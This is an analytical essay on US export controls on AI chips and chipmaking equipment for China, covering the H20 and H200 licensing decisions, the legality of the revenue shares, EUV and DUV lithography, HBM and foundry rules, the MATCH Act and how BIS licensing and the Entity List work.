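Nvidia's H20, L20 and L2 each fall just below a different threshold in the rule. At a TPP of 2,400, the H20 would have needed a license, because its density is well above 1.6. Just below 2,400, the density limit is 3.2, and the H20 is under it. The H20 was therefore within 1.4% of the fastest chip Nvidia could sell freely on a die of that size. The L20, with a reported TPP of 1,912, has a density of about 3.1, just under the 3.2 limit. The L2 has a reported TPP of 1,544, just under the 1,600 threshold.

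| Chip | TPP | Connections (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | License |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | License | License |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

The H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 by TPP, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the same ratio. This comparison is misleading for chips that run a finished model instead of training a new one. Such a chip has to read the model's numbers from memory to produce each piece of text, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35, and Patel and colleagues say it runs language models more than 20% faster. Its connections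 also work at full speed because the 2023 rule no longer limited them.

### The H20: a notice, a reversal and a 15% share

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI, she would control it the very next day. Within ten days, she also said that American companies "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, takes this to include the H20. Her department did not restrict the H20 during the rest of her term.

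The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 without publishing a rule. Officials told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed, the two strengths that TPP doesn't measure. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. AMD, its main American competitor, faced the same requirement for its MI308 chip. A notice of this kind binds only the company that receives it, and the public learned of this one because Nvidia had to tell its shareholders.

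Three months later the administration reversed itself, again without issuing a rule. Nvidia announced in mid-July that officials had assured it of licenses. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for this in meetings at the White House and in Beijing, according to Becher. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, defended the decision by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Chinese developers should become dependent on American technology.

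The licenses, worth billions of dollars, came in August, after Huang had met Trump. Trump then told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue from the chips and settled for 15%. AMD accepted the same terms. At the end of the month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it.

Chinese officials then did much of what the April notice was meant to do. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In August, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to 26 October 2025, a 15% share of which would be about $7.5 million.

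### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October 2025. On 8 December he announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. He had declined to allow the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips designed for China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

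The H200 has the same processor die as the H100, with more and faster memory. Nvidia lists the same arithmetic speed for both chips, so the H200's TPP is also 15,832. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes this as almost ten times the export threshold. That threshold is a TPP of 1,600, below which the 2023 rule allows chips of any density to be exported. The H200's TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, previously the best Nvidia chip that China could buy.

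The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), presents the rule as following from what Trump had said. The rule offers case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory speed of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is much closer to them, at 20,800 and about 6,000, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*.

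In 2023 Nvidia designed chips to fall within the export limits. This time the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the limits to fit chips already on the market. To keep companies from designing to the limits again, it confined the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. This excludes any chip designed later to come in just under the limit, at 20,999.

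An applicant has to meet several other conditions:

- American customers must not wait longer for their own orders, and foundries must not shift capacity away from them to make the chips for China.
- The processing power of a given product sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received of it since its launch.
- The buyer must not be a military user, must screen the people who rent the chips over a network, and must describe its physical security.
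- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.

The volume condition is looser than it may seem, because it counts all deliveries since launch. If Nvidia had delivered two million H200s to American customers, it could send a million to China. The screening conditions depend heavily on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter, although BIS says it will routinely check the certifications. The rule keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Shenzhen company has a better chance of getting H200s for Shenzhen than for a data center in Malaysia.

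The government can collect its 25% because only exports from the United States qualify for the easier treatment. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China must first enter the United States, where the laboratory tests them and customs officers can charge a tariff. Trump created that tariff by proclamation on 14 January 2026, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centers and several other domestic uses.

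### May the government charge for permission to export?

The legal publisher JD Supra describes the December announcement as permission to sell "in exchange for a 25% fee". If the charge is a fee for permission to export, it may be unlawful. The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, and the Supreme Court has read these words strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance for exported goods. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exporters because the government based the charge on the value of the cargo rather than on each exporter's use of harbor services.

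The 15% share of H20 revenue has the same defect, since it rises with the price of the chips regardless of the cost of handling an application. Another objection is that the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers, forbids any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application.

Nvidia and AMD's agreement to pay is a weak defense under the statute, even if it lets defenders call the share a bargain and not a tax. A company that needs a license can hardly refuse, and its consent doesn't give officials a power that Congress has withheld. The administration seems to have seen the problem, because it structured the 25% charge on the H200 quite differently.

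The 25% charge is easier to defend as an import tariff. The Constitution bans taxes only on exports, and in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) the Supreme Court let the president use Section 232 to put license fees on imported oil. Opponents can argue that a court should look at what the tariff does. The chips enter the country only to be exported, and because of the exemptions the burden falls largely on chips that go abroad. The United States often refunds duties on re-exported goods, and a tariff that it keeps after the chips have left works much like an export tax. I expect a court would find this harder to decide than the H20 case, where the government had no tariff to point to.

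A court may never have to decide this. A plaintiff must have an injury of its own, and Nvidia and AMD, which have the clearest injury, would rather pay than lose their licenses. A member of Congress or a taxpayer probably could not show enough harm.

The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. The sums are not yet large by federal standards, but the conflict would grow if sales increased.

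### What Nvidia shipped

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026 that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China and Hong Kong under the licenses, and called the quantity trivial. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that BIS had by then approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance.

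Deliveries then rose sharply. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave investors the figure on 17 November. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast, but did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. The sales made up about 2% of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue that Xinhua reported. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the 25% tariff on them came to $600 million.

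Beijing's import restrictions are the most likely reason for the halt. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, which roughly matches those deliveries. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion at the same price, so most of them cannot be part of the $2.4 billion. It is also unclear how so many chips reached Hong Kong under the licenses, since US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China and Kessler had reported so few shipments in July.

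The Information reported in November 2026 that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. If the report is right, the official in charge of judging each application on its merits was also pushing for approvals. Faster approvals don't necessarily mean looser standards, and the pressure may be justified if the agency is slow. But pressure from the head of the agency matters more under case-by-case review than it did under a presumption of denial.

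### The arguments for and against selling

Huang argues that China will have AI chips regardless and that the United States is better off if they are Nvidia's. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write programs for its software, CUDA, and find it hard to switch. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they write for Huawei's chips instead, and Huawei gains customers at home and abroad. Sales to China also help pay for Nvidia's research.

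The administration adopted much of this argument. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump on the benefits for American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, and Kessler on strengthening "the American technology ecosystem".

Opponents reply that the H200 is too powerful to sell. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress judged that developers could use it for frontier training throughout 2026 and called the sales a substantial departure from a strategy of denying rivals powerful computing. Even the modest deliveries of 2026 add considerable computing power. China's DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. An H200 calculates at the same rate, so 10,000 H200s could supply as many chip-hours in under 12 days.

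Much of the disagreement is about whether H200s would replace Huawei chips or add to them. If Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes, because it lacks the machines and memory to make more, Nvidia takes no business from it and China ends up with more computing power. If Huawei has chips to spare, Nvidia's argument is much stronger. AsiaOne's account supports the opponents of H200 sales, since Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power while Beijing was limiting H200 imports. Beijing would hardly need import limits to get companies to buy Chinese chips if they already preferred them.

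The limits also weaken the argument that sales would keep China dependent. China would stay dependent only if its companies bought large quantities of chips for years, and Beijing restricted purchases to prevent that. The American reversals over the H20 in 2025 gave Beijing another reason to restrict them.

But the large influx of computing power that opponents feared had not reached mainland China by November 2026, again largely because of Beijing. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about the same combined total processing performance (TPP) as four million H20s, and Chinese officials could decide to let them in.

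## Why restrict the machines and memory as well as the chips?

A country that cannot buy AI chips can try to make its own, and its chipmakers gain the customers that Nvidia loses under a ban. BIS therefore restricts chipmaking machines and memory as well as chips.

Machines are also easier to control than chips. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase. ASML sold 48 EUV machines and 279 of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). An EUV machine ships in dozens of crates, and the buyer needs ASML's engineers to assemble it and ASML's parts to keep it running. Each sale also matters more, because a lithography machine can print chips for 20 years.

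The drawback of equipment controls is that they act slowly. A factory that can't buy new machines keeps using its old ones, so the controls limit how much output can grow over several years but have little effect on next year's output.

### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

A lithography machine works like a slide projector that shrinks the picture. It shines light onto a mask carrying the circuit pattern and focuses a small image of it on a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength:

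half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometers and keep a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometers with an NA of 0.33. The theoretical limits are therefore:

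DUV: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nanometers

EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 10 nanometers

In practice they are about 38 and 13.

EUV light is very hard to produce and handle. ASML's machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning each into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so after 11 reflections about 2% (0.7¹¹) is left for the wafer. For years the light source was too weak for a factory to use.

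ASML solved this with a lot of help. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers, both in Germany, and the light source comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013. US national laboratories did much of the early research. ASML delivered its first research machines in 2006, but phones with EUV-made chips didn't go on sale until 2019. Nikon and Canon tried too but gave up. A new entrant would have to spend billions over a decade or more to compete for a few dozen sales a year, which probably explains why no company outside China is trying very hard.

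### How older machines print finer lines

Engineers can get past the DUV limit by splitting a dense pattern into two or more sparse ones. They print and etch the first, then print the next in the gaps. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines in 2018. (Such labels are brand names and no longer give the size of any part of the chip.) SMIC used the same approach to make Huawei's 2023 phone processor.

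Extra passes reduce both yield, the share of chips that work, and output. Suppose each pass ruins 1% of the chips and a chip has ten layers with very fine patterns. With one pass per layer, 0.99¹⁰ or 90% of the chips survive, compared with 0.99⁴⁰ or 67% with four passes. The wafer also goes through the machines four times as often for those layers, so at equal speed the factory gets less than a fifth as many good chips from each machine-hour. DUV machines are faster per pass, which makes up part of the difference, but every extra pass must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometers.

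Intel, which was free to buy any machine, tried to make its 10-nanometer chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and was about three years late. SMIC has had trouble too. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of the Huawei AI chips SMIC made were usable, up from 20% a year earlier. That yield is poor but improving, and a government that wants chips badly enough can pay for the defective ones.

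### Etching, deposition, inspection and repair

Lithography only marks out the pattern. Deposition machines lay down thin films, etching machines cut the pattern into them, and inspection machines detect defects early enough to correct the process. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in deposition and etching. KLA, also American, leads in inspection.

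A factory without EUV needs more deposition and etching machines. One common way to double the number of lines is to coat the sides of each printed line with a film and then remove the line, which leaves two thin walls in its place. Repeating the process gives four. This method replaces difficult exposures with extra deposition and etching, so a country that restricts only lithography still allows the sale of much of the equipment the method needs.

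Chip factories depend on their equipment suppliers for parts and repairs, and the October 2022 rules used this too. They barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, and within days Applied Materials, Lam and KLA pulled engineers out of the main plant of YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory. Losing service hurts a factory sooner than losing access to new machines, because it affects the machines already installed.

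Many American equipment controls depend on which plant will use the machine, so a Chinese company can buy one for a plant that makes older chips and later move it to another plant. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers want controls on whole companies for this reason. Foreign-owned plants in China raise a similar problem. Until 2025, a few foreign chipmakers could import most American equipment for these plants without individual licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) page records that the agency ended this in August 2025 and said it would license what existing plants needed to run, but not expansion or better technology. Samsung and SK hynix then received licenses for 2026 only, so two of the world's largest memory makers must renew their permission each year.

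### Bringing in the Dutch and the Japanese

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a license to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Trump administration had lobbied against the sale for months and had given Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on it when he visited the White House in July 2019. The Dutch government did not renew the license, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

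Getting the allies to restrict DUV machines took longer. The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022 without waiting for the allies, and the toolmakers complained that ASML and Tokyo Electron could take their business. Sullivan, as national security adviser, led the talks with Dutch and Japanese officials. Biden met Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in January 2023, and later that month, on the 27th, the three governments reached an agreement in Washington, which they did not publish.

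Japan began to require export licenses for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for its newer deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines on 1 September. Neither rule named China. The Dutch rule left out two slightly older ASML models that can also print advanced chips by repeated exposure, and both governments left their companies largely free to service machines already in China. Chinese chipmakers used the delays and gaps to stock up on equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about a seventh in 2022 to well over a third in 2024.

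In October 2023, BIS closed one gap on its own by applying the EAR to the two older models when they were bound for advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models in September 2024 and extended its controls to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Sullivan, Rutte and Kishida have all left the offices they held in 2023, but the controls they agreed on are still in place. Their personal bargain became fairly durable law only because the Dutch and Japanese governments wrote it into their own rules.

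### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering setting the equipment controls itself. Members introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes a ban on selling the most essential machines anywhere in China, whatever chips the buyer makes. The ban would cover at least DUV immersion machines, which use a film of water, and etching machines that work at very low temperatures. The committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also require a yearly review to identify other chokepoint machines.

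The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would extend its foreign direct product rule to their companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill would also name five Chinese chip companies in the statute: Huawei, SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and the foundry Hua Hong. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* considers the clause on servicing critical and points out that no later administration could undo the controls by itself.

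The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill on 8 December 2026. The text contains the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Neither chamber had voted on it by 9 December, but a vote was possible within days. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the sudden support to bipartisan criticism of Huang and doubts about whether Nvidia's leaders had obeyed the export laws. The bills had been in the works for months, but the rules for lithography machines may depend on a scandal about chips.

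The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, and said that Europeans must be able to decide their own economic future. ABC News cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the bill threatens €5–7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or 15–21% of its total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025. Morningstar added that ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere because demand is strong. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion.

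The remaining objection, about sovereignty, is harder to answer. The United States can probably force compliance for now, since ASML's light sources come from California. But it also needs Dutch officials to check licenses and investigate violations, and they can choose how much effort to put into that work.

### How Applied Materials came to pay $252 million

The United States added SMIC to its Entity List in December 2020. Applied Materials then needed a license to keep selling it ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how the silicon conducts electricity.

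Hoodline's *Santa Clara Chip Titan Hit With $252 Million China Export Penalty* (2026) describes Applied Materials' "dual-build" process. The company shipped partly built machines and American components to its Korean subsidiary, which assembled and tested them and sent them on to SMIC. Applied Materials argued that the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines. Under customs law, enough processing can give a product a new country of origin. BIS replied that substantial transformation offers no protection under the EAR, and that the machines still needed a license.

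Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) counts 56 unlawful shipments worth about $126 million. The penalty was twice that value, the most the statute allows, and the second-highest the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has ever imposed. Applied Materials must also audit its compliance program. BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) adds that the employees and executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company. In its statement, Applied Materials (2026) blamed a misunderstanding of the rules.

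The maximum fine would deter a company from breaking such a rule on purpose less than it might seem. If the company earns a gross profit of half the sale price and is fined twice the price when caught, the sale is still profitable on average as long as the chance of a penalty is below 25%. The threat of losing the right to export is a stronger deterrent, but BIS would find it hard to use against one of the largest American toolmakers. The settlement in this case came in February 2026, more than three years after the last shipment in July 2022, and a fine doesn't recover the machines.

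### Memory as a limit on AI chips

The H20 runs trained models well because its memory is fast, and a rough calculation shows how much that matters. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it to produce each word or part of a word. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read the model about 48 times a second. Each pass takes roughly 140 billion operations, and the processor could do enough arithmetic for 14,000 passes a second. With a single user, the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time.

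Operators reduce the waste by serving many users with each reading, but each user's text takes up memory too. Memory speed and capacity therefore limit how many people a chip can serve, and a country that makes decent processors but lacks HBM gets much less out of them.

ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* outlines the December 2024 rule in which BIS restricted HBM. The rule requires a license to export a stack to China if its bandwidth in gigabytes per second, divided by its area in square millimeters, exceeds 2. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that threshold. A version of the foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to the Korean makers. The control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 with its HBM.

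China had time to stockpile HBM before the ban. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Chinese buyers had obtained about 13 million stacks, most of them from Samsung before the ban took effect. Huawei's best AI chips of that year used eight stacks each, so this was enough for 1.6 million chips, and the ban limits production only once that stock runs out.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports that BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List along with the HBM rule. BIS left out CXMT, the Chinese company most likely to make HBM, a gap the MATCH Act would close.

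### The foundry rule

A Chinese company can also get around the equipment controls by having another company order its chips from a foreign foundry. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered a matching chip, but Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China later wrote that exports of this kind had let Huawei obtain millions of dies, or bare chips.

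TSMC knew who its customer was but could not easily tell what the chip was for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains why in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Performance is hard to judge from a design file, contracts may forbid the foundry from studying the file, and another company may later package several modest dies into one powerful chip. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits.

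So in January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. It now presumes that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or better is a restricted data-center chip. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that this also takes away the exemption for slower chips meant for phones or laptops. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS began with a list of 33 approved companies, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers count as "authorized" for a time if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent and let the foundry report their orders to BIS.
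- **A count by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, well under half as many as an H100.
- **A count by a trusted packager.** One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the number.

Transistor count is a crude measure of a chip's speed, but the foundry can check the manufacturing process and the packager can check the count without relying on the designer's claims.

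After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the committee chairman complained that foundries could no longer tell whether the related foundry rule still applied. Designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. Days before the deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December, partly to give itself more time to process applications (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). After that date, a designer keeps its authorized status for only 180 days after applying. If officials take longer to decide, an honest Taiwanese company with a large chip could lose access to the first route.

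The November 2026 rule, which mostly concerns data centers abroad, settled the doubt by amending the presumption. Designers can no longer use either counting route if they or their parent company are in China, Russia, another country of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the scheme the rule is meant to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia and split an AI chip into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each.

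Until November, TSMC could package a camera chip with 12 billion transistors designed by a start-up in Singapore, confirm the transistor count and ship it. Now either BIS must approve the start-up as a designer or TSMC needs a license. A similar company in Germany can still rely on the count. Six Korean companies are on the list of approved packagers, and 이 reports fears that they and Samsung's foundry will lose orders from honest small designers.

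### China's own machines and memory

The most detailed public account of China's work on EUV is a Reuters investigation from December 2025. It found that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. The machine filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed 13 years to get from its first research machines to chips in phones. A follower can go faster because it knows which approach works and can study parts from older machines, but it also needs a supplier of optics comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML.

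China is closer to making its own DUV machines than its own EUV machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. The machine was designed for 28-nanometer chips, so SMIC would need repeated exposures to make AI chips with it. Testing one machine is also little evidence that Yuliangsheng can build dozens that run day and night. Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC already sell etching and deposition machines in quantity. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

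China may catch up soonest in memory. CXMT's 9% share of DRAM revenue shows that it can make ordinary memory in volume, and the further step of stacking it into HBM mostly requires etching, deposition and bonding. CXMT planned to produce HBM3 in 2026, about four years after SK hynix. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it had developed its own HBM, and that a chip due in late 2026 would read 4 terabytes a second, as fast as the H20 and somewhat slower than the H200. China's supply of AI chips depends more on how many good stacks the two companies can make than on these plans and specifications, and neither company has published a figure.

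## Who decides on licenses and blacklists?

Four departments formally share the power to grant licenses and add companies to the Entity List. People familiar with BIS say much of that power has moved since 2025 to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

### The path of a license application

An exporter applies to BIS online and describes the item, the buyer and the intended use. BIS has nine days for a first review, after which it usually refers the application to the Defense, State and Energy departments. Each has 30 days to recommend approving it, denying it or sending it back for missing information. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the application moves up through four stages, which the audit office of the US Congress describes in GAO's *Export Controls* (2025):

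1. **Operating Committee.** Officials from the four departments discuss the case, and the chair, whom the commerce secretary appoints, decides it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA send members who cannot vote.
2. **Advisory Committee on Export Policy.** Assistant secretaries from the same departments vote.
3. **Export Administration Review Board.** The four secretaries vote, with the commerce secretary in the chair.
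4. **The president.**

A department that disagrees with the result at one stage can appeal to the next. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days. The 90-day clock stops only in a few situations, such as while an applicant answers questions, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Under this procedure, any of the other departments can appeal an approval all the way to the president. They can do much less about delays, because there is nothing to appeal until someone makes a decision.

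BIS was already departing from the procedure before 2025. Defense Department officials told GAO about seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. BIS confirmed this for five of them and said the conditions were redundant or irrelevant. The Defense Department found out only because its staff looked up the old licenses as precedents. Reviewers also told GAO that they sometimes recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because the process gave them information about the buyer that they could not easily get from BIS's computer systems.

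### How a company gets on the Entity List

A different group, the End-User Review Committee, votes on Entity List entries. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal.

A company gets no hearing before it is listed, though it can ask for removal afterward. The committee does not have to prove that the company broke any rule. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other firms because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting AI chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred.

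The listing takes effect only when BIS publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. This means the Commerce Department can hold up a listing that the committee has already approved.

### What the 2018 act leaves to the executive

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the executive branch to regulate exports and to keep a list of foreign parties that threaten national security or foreign policy. The act leaves it almost entirely to officials to decide which chips, countries and companies to restrict.

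The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can usually issue a rule without first taking public comment on a draft, as it did with the Huawei rule of 2020. Its November 2026 rule on chips and remote access took effect on the day of publication, and the public then had 60 days to comment. BIS must still take comments before it controls what the act calls "emerging and foundational technologies".

The limits on court review matter just as much. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, people harmed by a federal rule can normally ask a court to overturn it as arbitrary, but the 2018 act exempts most export controls. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang that BIS had listed over forced labor. The judges held that the 2018 act ruled out an ordinary challenge, so Esquel could argue only that BIS had clearly exceeded its legal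 powers, which they thought unlikely to succeed. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but a foreign company without property or operations in the United States has few constitutional rights. American exporters are in a better position, but they still have trouble enforcing the 90-day limit because the usual lawsuit over an agency's delay also relies on the 1946 act.

Congress keeps some influence over BIS by setting its budget, confirming its leaders and demanding information from it. In August 2025, Congress amended the act to require yearly reports on license applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

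### ZTE: a president reverses a ban

In March 2017 ZTE agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion to settle charges that it had illegally shipped American equipment to Iran and North Korea. As part of the settlement, BIS imposed a seven-year export ban but suspended it as long as ZTE kept to the agreement. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees involved, many of whom had received their full bonuses, and activated the ban. The ban, called a denial order, is stricter than an Entity List entry because it forbids anyone to supply the company with items subject to the EAR. ZTE could not make phones without American chips and software, and on 9 May it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

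Four days later President Trump wrote on social media that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, adding that he had told the Commerce Department to get it done. The next day he linked the decision to trade talks and to "my personal relationship with President Xi". Under a June settlement, ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted a US-selected compliance team for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July.

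Senators of both parties tried to restore the ban through the annual defense bill, which the Senate passed by 85 votes to 10. Negotiators dropped that clause from the final bill, which Trump signed that August. The bill included the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the executive branch permanent export control powers and did not limit a president's ability to overrule BIS in a single company's case, as Trump had just done.

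Trump broke no rule in the ZTE case, and his administration got a larger penalty and closer supervision than the 2017 settlement had provided. But his stated reasons had little to do with whether ZTE would obey the law in future, and they showed Beijing that it could negotiate over an American export penalty. In the H20 and H200 decisions of 2025, the president again settled the matter and BIS worked out the details afterward.

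### Checking Senator Warren's figures

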